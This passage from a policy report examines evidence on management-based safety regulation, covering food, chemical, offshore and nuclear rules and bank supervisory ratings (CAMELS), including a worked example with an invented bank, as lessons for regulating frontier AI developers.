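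These numbers have no comparison group, and the department did not choose plants at random, so the results partly reflect which plants it tested. The rules also combined the plans with a limit on *Salmonella*, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Even so, the rise and fall suggest that plants' performance may worsen again once they have written their plans, and that pressure from officials can reverse this.

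Coglianese and Crum cite an evaluation by Minor and Parrett (2017), which found fewer illnesses after the Food and Drug Administration required HACCP plans from juice makers. Such a rule can reduce illness and still cost more than it is worth. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which opposes HACCP rules, describes one programme that needed to cut illness by only 14–17% to cover its costs, but a study four years later concluded that the costs could "plausibly exceed" the benefits.

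### Process-safety and offshore rules

The evidence on explosions and fires is weaker. US rules of 1992 and 1996 require plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to work out how a serious accident could happen and plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Nash report that Paul Kleindorfer analyzed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities and linked accident rates to economic conditions, regulation and pressure from local communities. But the planning rules covered all these facilities, so he could not compare them with similar plants that had no duty to plan.

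Britain changed its offshore rules after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 of the 229 people on board. Officials had previously enforced many detailed requirements. Under the 1992 rules, an installation may not operate unless its operator has written a "safety case". This document must identify the installation's major hazards and show that the operator has made the risks as low as is reasonably practicable. These rules are much stricter than the American AI laws, under which Marlow can release a model without persuading any official that it is safe.

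Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, examined oil and gas leaks on British installations from 1995 to 2011. Leaks are a useful measure because they are common and can lead to disaster, as one did on Piper Alpha. The researchers found that leaks fell by 3.2% to 3.6% a year, or about 40% over the period, after allowing for the installations' age, type, location and water depth. They credit the companies' and the regulator's commitment to the aims of the safety-case rules.

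The data do not establish that safety cases caused the improvement. The new rules applied to the whole industry, so there is no comparison group, and the downward trend is no longer statistically significant once the model includes the oil price. The timing is also odd. Separate estimates for each year show almost no change from 1995 to 2004, followed by a drop to about 40% below the 1995 level in 2008, so if safety cases caused the improvement, it took more than a decade to appear. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like a problem with the data.

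Governments also tend to adopt these rules just after a disaster, which makes it hard to tell whether the rules themselves reduced harm. *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Bennear, 2015) found that the United States, Britain and Norway have converged on a similar mix of strict liability, prescribed technology and management-based rules, largely in response to accidents. After an accident kills 167 people on one company's platform, managers at other companies will probably take more care whether or not the law changes.

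Near misses can provide useful evidence where accidents are too rare to count, but the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* warns that near misses may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough for regulators to base legal limits on them. An AI regulator could still use them to decide where to look.

### Plans that change nothing

Krawiec (2003) argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that many corporate compliance programmes are for show. American law often treats companies more leniently if they have such a programme, so they have a reason to adopt one whether or not it works. She found little evidence that ethics codes and similar programmes deter misconduct. She mainly studied corporate wrongdoing, not industrial accidents, but an AI law that rewards developers for having a risk management framework creates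 the same incentive.

A plan can also fail when head office sincerely supports it. For *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) interviewed people in Australian mining companies that had sophisticated safety systems. At some mines, staff distrusted the managers who had imposed the system and treated it as mere paperwork. An inspector who read only the corporate documents would have missed the difference between these mines and the better ones.

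BP's oil refinery in Texas City had most of the documents the 1992 process-safety rule required, including start-up procedures, hazard analyses and a policy for reviewing changes to the site. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit despite its policy. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off on safety steps they had not completed. Managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, such as falls, which is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

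The federal workplace-safety agency had visited the refinery mostly after individual deaths, and had not made a planned inspection of how it managed explosion risks. After the disaster, the agency found about 300 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million. An inspection could have found many of these faults before the disaster, so the case is stronger evidence against leaving a firm's risk management plan unsupervised than against requiring a plan.

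Managers' commitment may be the hardest thing for a regulator to change. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of pulp and paper mills by Robert Kagan, who sorted managers into five types, from "true believers" to "environmental laggards". Mills with more committed managers polluted less, other things being equal. If commitment produces both good plans and good results, making a laggard write a plan may achieve little. But some well-meaning managers also fail because they have no system for finding problems, and a required plan could help them a lot. Bennear's results suggest that enough factories had such managers to make a difference, since the laws she studied applied to willing and unwilling managers alike.

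### How the US nuclear regulator graded management

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to grade how well companies ran their nuclear plants. It began its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every 18 months, a board of NRC officials reviewed what inspectors had seen at a plant and gave it a grade from 1 (superior) to 3 (acceptable) in each of several areas. By the mid-1990s, these were operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. The NRC published the grades.

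Plant owners complained that the grades were subjective and that the NRC's regional offices applied different standards. They had a financial reason to care, because investors read the grades too. Other critics thought the NRC was too lenient. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined three troubled plants, including Millstone in Connecticut. It found that the NRC had let their owners leave safety problems uncorrected for too long. The NRC suspended the grades in 1998, under pressure from the industry and from senators who threatened to cut its budget.

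The replacement, which the NRC introduced at all plants in 2000, relies on things that officials can count or calculate. Owners report a set of indicators every quarter, such as how often a reactor has shut down unexpectedly. Up to three such shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation count as green, more than three as white, more than six as yellow and more than 25 as red. Inspectors' findings get the same colours, based where possible on how much the fault raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. Plants with worse colours get more inspections.

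Owners could now predict what the NRC would do, but the new system could still miss bad management. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered the plant a good performer. Even with good indicators, the NRC still needed some judgement about management. It later told inspectors to pay more attention to safety culture, which includes whether staff feel free to raise problems and whether managers act on them.

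An AI regulator could not yet copy the colours. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of a meltdown because they have detailed models of how a reactor fails. Nobody can calculate how much Marlow's two-day test raises the chance of a biological attack in the same way.

The nuclear industry also rates itself. Companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island, when they realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years, and INPO rates it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a poor rating embarrasses a company in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer reportedly considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so bad management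 can cost a company money before an accident happens.

Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with INPO, but it also stops outsiders from testing whether the ratings predict anything. Peer pressure also has limits. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but major change came only after the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. Frontier developers also have an interest in one another's safety, since a disaster at one would hurt them all, but they compete much more directly than regional electricity companies did. Marlow, for example, would not want a rival's engineers looking at its unreleased models.

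### How much of this carries over to AI

Coglianese and Crum make a detailed case for management-based AI rules, but they cite only two sources as evidence that such rules reduce harm: Bennear on pollution, and Minor and Parrett on juice. Otherwise they argue by analogy with industries such as chemicals, where plants vary widely, as AI systems do. One of their examples is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is plausible, but a reviewer might also have missed the need for it.

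The analogy with pollution is weakest on cost. A factory that studies its waste sometimes finds a way to save money, and Coglianese and Nash explain that it might never have looked without a legal duty to plan. They also report that many experts at the conference they summarise doubted that planning alone could get firms to invest heavily. In the earlier example, careful management costs Marlow $500 million a year. A duty to plan might get Marlow to make cheap improvements, such as limiting who can copy a model, but an official would probably have to order the expensive ones.

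Outside checking has the most support in these studies. Bui found that penalties for not reporting worked only where officials could monitor the chemical. At Texas City, nobody compared the paperwork with actual practice until people had died. Coglianese and Crum also conclude that some form of audit is necessary, because firms may otherwise let their plans deteriorate. The audit has to compare the plan with what staff actually do.

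A firm also needs enough skilled staff to plan well. When the US pipeline regulator extended its planning rules to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they had too few engineers to comply, according to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*. They preferred fixed instructions. This should not be a serious problem for frontier developers, which are rich and employ many of the people who best understand their models, but their regulators are more likely to be short of skilled staff. The National Academies warn that management-based rules will disappoint if the regulator cannot enforce them, which is a real risk for an office as small as New York's.

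None of the outcome studies tests whether officials can judge the quality of management. Bennear compared factories that had to plan with factories that did not, without separating good plans from bad ones. Coglianese and Crum would let regulators demand more where an AI tool has a bad record, including official approval of the company's plan, but officials can only do that well if they can recognise a good plan. The NRC tried to make this kind of judgement with its grades, and gave them up after 18 years. US bank examiners have graded management since 1979, and enough banks have failed since then for researchers to compare the grades with later outcomes.

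## How bank examiners turn evidence about management into a rating

An American bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Larger banks must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a rush of withdrawals. Officials can check both requirements from a bank's accounts, but they also send examiners into the bank, because a bank can meet every requirement while becoming more likely to fail.

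### Why banks need examiners as well as rules

Officials can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney, but Tarullo points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that they cannot measure whether a bank is keeping its risk of failure below, say, 1%. So they regulate capital and liquidity instead. Capital rules give each type of asset a weight, based mainly on how such assets performed in the past, and require more capital for assets with higher weights.

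Banks can exploit these weights without breaking a rule. The first international capital rules gave a weight of zero to a promise to lend for up to a year, but 50% to a longer promise. Banks then offered many credit lines that lasted just under a year, which were riskier than the mix regulators expected when they chose zero. After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" lines while privately assuring customers they will honour them. Banks do not formally report these lines, so an official would have to be inside the bank to notice.

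A bank can also undermine the capital rules through incompetence. The risk weight for a mortgage is based on the assumption that somebody checked whether the borrower could repay. Investors see only the total amount of lending, and carelessly made loans can perform well for years until a recession. A bank can move money into a new kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer can change its products. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, appears to have complied with its capital rules for most of the period that investigators later reviewed.

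Tarullo thinks this argument means examiners should stop a bank from defeating the purpose of a rule, but should not quietly impose a stricter rule of their own. That line is hard to draw in practice. Under the CAMELS definitions, for instance, examiners can give a bank a poor capital rating even if it holds more than the legal minimum. The poor rating might correct for risks that the weights miss, or it might just raise the minimum for that bank.

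### Evidence that examiners can see but not prove

In *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), economists Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend distinguish rules from supervision by the information each can use. They assume that rules can depend only on "hard" information, such as how much capital a bank has, while supervisors can also use "soft" information, such as whether the bank sidelines its risk managers when it makes important decisions.

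In a more formal version of the argument, they say that rules need verifiable information and supervision needs only observable information. A fact is observable if an official can see it for herself, and verifiable if she could also prove it to an outsider, such as a court. An official could use Marlow's test logs to prove that its testers had two days. After several interviews, she might also conclude that the testers had learned not to bring bad news to the executive in charge. She could be right and still be unable to prove it, so a fine would be a poor way to deal with the problem.

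Soft information is also less reliable. In the economists' model, a supervisor may get a reassuring signal from a bank in trouble or a worrying signal from a sound one. More monitoring makes the signal more accurate and also discourages the bank from taking excessive risks.

### What the grades cover

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of US banking regulators, adopted the rating system in 1979. It revised the system in 1996, adding the sixth component and putting more emphasis on risk management. Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The last column of the table shows the grades for Halden, an invented bank with $2 billion in assets, sound finances and weak controls.

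| Component | What examiners ask | Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Could the owners' money absorb likely losses? | 1 |
| Asset quality | Will borrowers repay? | 2 |
| Management | Can the board and executives find and control the bank's risks? | 3 |
| Earnings | Are profits large and steady enough to support the bank? | 1 |
| Liquidity | Could the bank meet withdrawals without heavy losses? | 2 |
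| Sensitivity to market risk | How much would a change in interest rates or other prices hurt it? | 2 |

The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) lists twelve factors for the Management rating. Five concern how the bank controls its risks: how well the board and executives oversee it, whether they prepare for new risks, whether internal policies are adequate and staff follow them, whether managers get accurate and timely information, and whether audits and internal controls work. Examiners also consider whether one person dominates the bank, whether it has enough capable managers and successors, and whether pay is reasonable and insiders avoid enriching themselves. Finally, they assess whether the bank obeys the law, acts on recommendations from auditors and supervisors, and is willing to serve its community's banking needs.

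The twelfth factor in the Management rating is the bank's overall performance and risk profile. The rating therefore depends partly on results, and a profitable bank may get a better rating than its controls warrant.

A Management rating of 2 allows minor weaknesses that matter little to the bank's safety. A 3 means managers *may* be failing to identify or control significant risks. A 4 means they are failing to do so and must act immediately, and a 5 means their failure now threatens the bank's survival. Examiners take the bank's size and complexity into account, so a small, simple bank can get a good rating with fairly basic systems.

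### One examination from start to finish

Halden's supervisor is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks and examines many of the smaller ones. The FDIC examines Halden in 2025 under the 1996 definitions.

The FDIC starts gathering evidence long before examiners visit a bank. Every bank files a financial report each quarter, and an FDIC case manager looks into any unusual figures. The agency also contacts each well-rated bank about halfway between examinations. FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025) lists other signs that could affect when examiners visit, including infighting among executives, a change of auditor, anonymous tips, and the death or disappearance of a banker. Halden's quarterly reports show that its lending on commercial property has grown by 40% in a year.

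A supervisor phones Halden at least 90 days before the examination. The lead examiner writes a description of the bank's business and risks. The FDIC's *Risk-Focused, Forward-Looking Safety and Soundness Supervision* (2021) directs examiners to spend more time on high-risk areas and make only basic checks elsewhere. She therefore asks for the property-lending policy, the minutes of the committee that approves loans, the internal audit reports, and a list of the 200 property loans Halden has made since the last examination. Her team reads much of this material before arriving at the bank.

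Examiners must have access to all of a bank's records and employees. Halden's head of risk tells them she reviews every large loan before the bank approves it. A junior loan officer says the chief lending officer has usually promised the money by then. Examiners also meet with executives, and directors can attend. These meetings help examiners judge the managers' experience and leadership.

The team then checks whether people do what the documents say. Halden's policy requires an independent valuation of a property before the bank lends against it, and executives have told the board that four of the 200 loans broke this rule. Examiners pick 30 of the loans at random and find six without a valuation, so the executives' report must be wrong.

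A sample of 30 is much more likely to catch a common fault than a rare one. If 20 of the 200 loans had a fault, the sample would miss all of them only about 3% of the time. If four did, it would miss all four about half the time.

Examiners do fewer of these checks when a bank's own controls prove reliable, since they can then use its internal reports. At Halden they do more, and the lead examiner gets her manager's written agreement to widen the review. The team also tests the model Halden uses to predict how higher interest rates would affect its profits. Last year, depositors moved their money to better-paying accounts much faster than the model predicted, and nobody at Halden updated the model. Because the bank's exposure to interest rates is small, the failure to update it hurts Halden's Management rating more than its rating for market risk.

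Halden's executives reply, correctly, that their loan losses are lower than those of similar banks, but most of the property loans are too new to have gone bad. Examiners do compare banks with one another, but the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) explains that the council kept such comparisons out of the rating definitions so that examiners would not rely too heavily on statistics to justify a grade.

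The lead examiner cannot set the grades alone. She discusses them with her field supervisor and the case manager, and generally has to contact the regional office before she tells a bank about a grade of 3 or worse. She then explains her findings to Halden's executives, warns them that the grades are tentative, and hears their objections. Afterwards the case manager checks that the evidence supports each grade and that the grades fit the official definitions, and the regional director or a deputy gives final approval. The FDIC aims for a median of 75 days from the start of the on-site work to sending the report.

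The report goes to Halden's board of directors. Because the Management rating is 3, the lead examiner must also meet the board or one of its committees. Halden cannot reveal the report or its ratings without its regulator's written consent, except in very limited circumstances. Its investors and depositors will probably never learn that it got a 3, whereas anyone could read the grades that the NRC gave nuclear plants.

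### How the Management rating affects the composite

Examiners reach the composite rating by judgement, not by averaging the six component grades. They can give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank, and under the 1996 text they are to give Management "special consideration". Halden's grades average 1.83. With a Management rating of 2 instead of 3, the average would have been 1.67, so if examiners had used the average, weak controls would hardly have affected the result.

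A bank with a composite rating of 1 generally has no component worse than 2. Halden could therefore have received a 1 if its controls had been satisfactory, but a Management rating of 3 normally limits it to a composite of 2.

Halden's composite rating could also fall to a 3. A composite 2 fits a bank with moderate weaknesses that its board and managers are able and willing to correct. A composite 3 fits a bank whose managers may lack the ability or the will to do so in reasonable time. If Halden's board stops making loans without valuations and hires a stronger audit team, the examiners will probably choose 2. With the same loans, profits and capital, the examiners could justify a 3 if they had complained about missing valuations at the last examination and the board had done nothing.

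In May 2026, the FFIEC reported in the Federal Register that an analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested Management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. The analysis may overstate how much weight examiners deliberately give to controls, because the Management rating also reflects the bank's performance, which affects the other ratings too. The FFIEC has proposed deleting the words "special consideration".

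Some commenters on the 1996 revision objected that the factors were subjective. The FFIEC replied that examiners could apply judgement reasonably but nobody could eliminate it. Examiners tried the new definitions in 185 examinations and found few significant differences from grades under the old ones. This trial was a good check that the new wording would not disrupt the system, but it did not test whether two examiners would give the same bank the same grade.

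### From a written criticism to closure

Most of what examiners tell a bank is not legally binding. They can raise minor problems in conversation. For the missing valuations, they would write a matter requiring attention, which tells the bank to correct a weakness but is not a formal legal order. The FDIC called its version a "matter requiring board attention" until 2026. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) reports that a new rule for the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took effect on 2 November. To issue a matter requiring attention, the two agencies now need to find a violation of banking law, or a practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or is likely to, according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026).

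If the bank does not respond, the FDIC can seek an informal agreement, such as a resolution in which the directors promise specific changes. Even a bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 can face this if its risk management is bad enough.

The ratings also affect how often a bank is examined and what its parent group can own. The FDIC can wait 18 months between examinations of a well-capitalised bank with less than $3 billion in assets, but only if its Management and composite ratings are both 1 or 2. A Management rating of 3 therefore puts Halden back on a 12-month cycle, even if its composite stays at 2. A banking group can own an investment bank only if its banks are "well managed", which federal law defines as a composite rating of 1 or 2 and a satisfactory rating for management.

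Agencies can also refuse a merger because they doubt the managers' competence. Tarullo thinks this pressure works well, since banks often fix problems more diligently while waiting for approval of a deal. A bank whose composite rating has just fallen to 3 or worse gets a letter telling it to obtain the regional director's agreement before growing substantially or making other large changes to its balance sheet.

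Poor ratings also raise a bank's deposit-insurance premium. Suppose a downgrade costs Halden an extra 0.03% a year on $1.8 billion, or $540,000. Halden would then save money by hiring a competent audit team for $300,000 a year, provided that this restores its rating.

The formal powers are much harsher. An agency can issue a cease-and-desist order requiring a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and can impose fines for violating the order. It can remove managers who have broken the law or taken part in unsafe practices that meet certain legal conditions. In the worst cases, the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance, or the authorities can close the bank.

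Supervision therefore still depends on penalties. Halden's directors have more reason to take an examiner's letter seriously because they know an order could follow. They can contest an order, so the agency needs facts it can prove. The six missing valuations would be strong evidence, but the junior loan officer's remark would be weak unless the examiners found documents to support it. Examiners can act informally on what they observe, but they usually have to support it with verifiable evidence before taking formal action.

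American supervisors once had fewer options. When Congress set up the OCC in 1863, the agency's main legal remedy was to close a bank that violated the banking statute. Closing a bank could deprive its area of credit, so the OCC sometimes let violations pass. It could also press a bank to change an imprudent practice that broke no law, but it had no legal recourse if the bank refused. In 1966 Congress gave the banking agencies the power to issue cease-and-desist orders and remove bank officials, and in 1978 it added fines.

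Even with more options, a supervisor may choose a response that is too mild. Eisenbach and his co-authors point out that once a bank has taken a risk, the best response for society may be fairly mild, but that banks would be more careful beforehand if supervisors could commit to a harsher one.

### Dedicated teams and the largest banks

Most banks get a visit like Halden's, and then the examiners leave. At larger, more complex or riskier banks, the FDIC examines continuously. A lead examiner, often with other dedicated staff, carries out a series of reviews over the year, each on a particular subject. The examiners send the bank a letter after each review, then combine the findings and set the ratings in an annual report. A permanent team, like those at the largest banks, can notice if a bank's risk managers lose influence between annual reports.

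Large banks get fewer supervisory hours for their size than small banks do. Using data on the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors worked, Liberty Street Economics reports that a bank twice as large as another gets 62% more hours, other things being equal. If that pattern held across a wider range, a bank ten times as large would get about five times the hours, or half as many for each dollar of assets. Some tasks take about as long at a large bank as at a small one, so this gap is not necessarily neglect. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) estimate that supervision has large economies of scale and that supervisors give large banks disproportionate weight.

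Supervisors also spend more time where there are problems. A bank rated 3 gets 66% more hours than a similar bank rated 1. After the 2008 crisis, attention to banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose by 65%, while attention to smaller banks fell by 19%. When banks in a Federal Reserve district are in distress, supervisors take the extra hours from small banks.

The Federal Reserve uses a separate rating system for the largest banking groups, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets, although the banks inside these groups still receive CAMELS ratings. It grades each group on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, using a four-level scale from "broadly meets expectations" to "deficient-2". There is no composite grade, so strong capital cannot offset poor governance. Until the Federal Reserve relaxed the system in 2025, a group with even one deficient grade lost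 its "well managed" status.

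## What supervisory ratings reveal about a bank's risk of failure

Banks are not allowed to disclose their CAMELS ratings, but researchers with access to the Federal Reserve's confidential records can compare the ratings with what later happened to each bank. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) does this for all US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. The data cover more than 200,000 examinations of around 10,000 banks, about 550 of which failed. The paper tests the composite rating, so even a good result would not prove that examiners can judge management.

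### Ratings in the years before a failure

Most failing banks decline slowly. Over about five years, borrowers stop repaying, profits turn into losses, the ratio of capital to assets falls by about 7 percentage points, and the composite rating worsens by about 2.5 grades. In the last year before failure, 70% of ratings are 5s and another 17% are 4s, while only 3% of ratings across all banks are 4s or 5s. Silicon Valley Bank, which had a composite rating of 2, was unusual, since only 7% of ratings in the last year before failure are 1s or 2s.

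The ratings look much less informative over a longer period. Banks that failed had a rating of 1 or 2 slightly more than half the time during their last five years.

In a presentation in February 2026, Correia and colleagues compared the composite rating with a few figures from banks' public accounts: income and capital, reliance on expensive funding, and loan growth. They tested each predictor on data they had not used to fit their models. Its score was how often it would assign the higher risk to the failing bank in a random pair of one failing and one surviving bank. A coin toss would score 0.50 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

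| Information used | Failure within one year | Failure four to five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Composite rating | 0.960 | 0.656 |
| Public accounts | 0.936 | 0.778 |
| Both | 0.957 | 0.790 |

One year ahead, the rating predicts failure slightly better than the accounts do, and combining the two improves the forecast. Four to five years ahead, the rating does worst and adds very little to the accounts. Loan growth alone scores 0.738, so an examiner worried about the 40% growth in Halden's property lending would be looking at one of the better early signs of failure. The researchers conclude that ratings are "reactive, rather than proactive".

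This counts against having supervisors judge management, because the main reason to do so is that bad controls should be visible before bad results. If examiners could recognise bad controls and gave them enough weight, the composite rating should be better at predicting failure several years ahead. But the rating could predict failure poorly partly because supervision works. If Halden gets a poor rating, fixes its controls and survives, the rating counts as a false alarm.

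### How often a poor rating is a false alarm

Even an accurate rating system produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a regulator has records for 10,000 bank-years (one bank observed for one year), and 100 of them end in failure. Suppose also that examiners gave a poor rating to 80% of the banks that were about to fail and to 5% of the sound ones.

| | Failed | Survived | Total |
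|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rating | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Good rating | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 poor ratings, or about 14%, came before a failure. The rating is still very informative, because a bank with a good rating had only a 0.2% chance of failing. A 14% chance of failure easily justifies sending examiners back to the bank, but a regulator that closed every bank with a poor rating would close about six sound banks for each one that was going to fail.

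Real failures are rarer than in this example. In Correia and colleagues' data, about 0.29% of observations came within a year of a failure. They found that a model based on the ratings could identify about 75% of failures while wrongly flagging less than 1% of sound banks, or close to 90% while wrongly flagging around 5%. At that failure rate, a warning would be right at least 18% of the time under the stricter cutoff and about 5% of the time under the looser one.

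A regulator also needs a lot of failures before it can know how good its ratings are. If examiners caught 80 of 100 failures, their true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88% (the 95% confidence interval). If they caught 8 of 10, it could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way takes about 250 failures, or 25,000 bank-years if 1% of banks fail each year. American banking can supply that many failures, but most of the recent ones came in a cluster after 2008 and shared the same causes, so researchers can learn less from them than from the same number of independent failures. Ten frontier AI developers with the same failure rate would take 2,500 years to produce 250 failures.

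### Whether supervisors predict failure or decide it

Discussing the paper at a Columbia University conference in February 2026, Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago called predicting failure one year ahead "a low bar". Simple accounting ratios have predicted corporate bankruptcy over short periods since the 1960s, and one formula, the Altman Z-score, is about 95% accurate a year in advance. Tomy suggests that supervisors may give a bank a rating of 5 only once outsiders can also see that it will fail, partly to protect their reputations.

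The rating definitions support this reading. Regulators designed the worst ratings to include banks with a high probability of "immediate or near term failure". An examiner who gives a 5 to a bank that has nearly run out of capital is applying the definition correctly, but is describing distress that already exists.

Supervisors also usually decide whether to close the bank. Modern American banks almost always close on a Friday, and another bank then typically takes over all the deposits. Sudden withdrawals very rarely precede the closure. A rating of 5 in March and a closure in November may therefore be two decisions by officials looking at the same evidence, who could predict the failure well because they had a large part in choosing when it happened.

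In their October 2025 abstract, Correia and colleagues wrote that supervisors anticipate most failures "with a high degree of accuracy". They dropped that claim from the abstract of the July 2026 revision. They now emphasise that supervisors typically decide to close banks based on hard information about book equity, which is a bank's capital as recorded in its accounts. They add that supervisors partly produce this information themselves, by making troubled banks recognise losses.

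A bank has considerable freedom to decide when to admit that a loan has gone bad, but examiners can challenge its decision. Correia and colleagues found that during the month of an examination and just after it, banks were much more likely to correct accounts they had already filed. When examiners visited a bank in the year before it failed, the bank then revised its capital downwards 30% of the time and upwards 2% of the time. Such revisions can account for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years.

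A bank might have planned to correct its accounts anyway and waited until the examination was over. To check this, the researchers looked at banks that alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. These banks corrected their accounts more often after federal examinations, which tend to be stricter, so examiners must have caused at least some of the corrections.

This complicates the comparison between ratings and public accounts, because the accounts probably include losses that a bank admitted only when an examiner insisted. If so, the ratings' small advantage at one year understates what examiners contribute, since the accounts also reflect some of their work.

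### What supervisors do with a troubled bank

Supervisors examine a bank much more often as it approaches failure. The average gap between examinations is 415 days across all banks but 177 days for banks in their last year before failure. The average examination also gets longer, from 31 days to 51. Federal agencies lead 87% of examinations in that last year, compared with 60% across all banks.

Supervisors also use their formal powers more on banks that later fail. Federal agencies had taken public enforcement action against more than 80% of the banks that failed, compared with 35% of those that survived. The most drastic type, prompt corrective action, applies when a bank's capital falls too low. Supervisors used it on only about a quarter of the failing banks, possibly because its legal conditions are strict, and almost never on surviving ones.

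Even with all this attention from supervisors, the FDIC lost an average of 23 cents for every dollar of a failed bank's assets. Supervisors may have acted too late in many of these cases, as Tomy suggests, but comparing failed and surviving banks can't show whether they did, because weak banks are more likely both to face enforcement actions and to fail.

### A test of strictness in the 2008 crisis

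Correia and colleagues used the alternating examination schedule to compare similar banks that received different treatment, so that they could measure the effect of strictness itself. As the 2008 crisis began, some state-chartered banks were due for a federal examination and others for a state one. The two groups looked almost identical at the end of 2007, with an average composite rating of 1.58 and capital of about 11% of assets in both.

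A bank that drew a strict examiner for a single early examination tended to get closer scrutiny throughout the crisis, because supervisors were soon so short of staff that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

Correia and colleagues estimate that stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, a very large effect given that only 3.4% of the banks in the sample failed. Among the banks that failed, those under stricter supervision closed about 14 months sooner and cost the FDIC less. The estimated saving was about 9% of a bank's assets, or $46 million for a bank with $500 million in assets. This figure is uncertain because it is based on only 116 failures. Part of the saving may also have come from closing banks that were in better condition to begin with.

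The extra failures were probably a benefit because some banks had already lost most of their capital, and lenient examiners let them stay open without admitting the losses. Owners of such a bank have a reason to gamble, because they keep the winnings if a risky loan pays off, while the FDIC bears most of the loss if it doesn't. Stricter supervisors also made banks cut dividends, which kept money in the banks. Counting failures is therefore not enough to judge a regulator's record, since better supervision may increase the number during a crisis.

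Stricter supervision also reduced banks' loan growth from 2008 to 2013 by 5.8 percentage points. Some of the missing loans would have gone to borrowers who could not repay, but lending to businesses also fell, and business loans had defaulted less than others during the crisis. In a November 2026 post for Liberty Street Economics, the researchers describe a trade-off between making bank failures cheaper and maintaining the supply of credit.

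Tomy accepts that this test is better designed than the prediction exercise, but notes that it compares stricter with more lenient supervision. The test cannot show how banks would behave without supervisors or how strict supervisors should be. It also covers only state-chartered banks with up to $10 billion in assets, so the results may not hold for the largest banks.

The test also weakens the case for treating failure as an objective check on ratings. Two banks with the same finances in 2007 could have different chances of failing because of which regulator's turn it was to examine them.

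### What examiners add to the data

In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much examiners add to what the accounts already reveal. If examiners added nothing, a regulator could save a lot of money by replacing them with a statistical model. The study covered 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, from 2005 to 2023. The Federal Reserve gives these companies a composite rating from 1 to 5 under a separate system from CAMELS. Neither this study nor the one by Correia and colleagues tested a Management rating.

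They first predict each rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and, if its shares are traded, its stock-market data. They then round the prediction to a whole grade and compare it with the examiner's rating. If the model predicts a 2 and the examiner gives a 3, the examiner was one grade tougher than expected.

The model explains about 70–80% of the variation in ratings. Outsiders could not predict ratings this well, because the previous rating is confidential and matters a great deal. A company whose last rating was one grade worse has a predicted rating 0.68 grades worse, other things being equal. Predicted and actual ratings differ by 0.22 grades on average, as they would if examiners departed from the model by one grade in 22 of every 100 examinations.

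Those departures could reflect private information, an examiner's temperament, or error. Beyhaghi and colleagues reason that if private information matters, the departures should be larger where examiners can learn more, and they found that pattern. Ratings were closer to the prediction by 0.027 grades when examiners worked off-site and by 0.033 grades when their office was more than 50 miles away. Ratings were also closer for companies with publicly traded shares, which outsiders already know a lot about.

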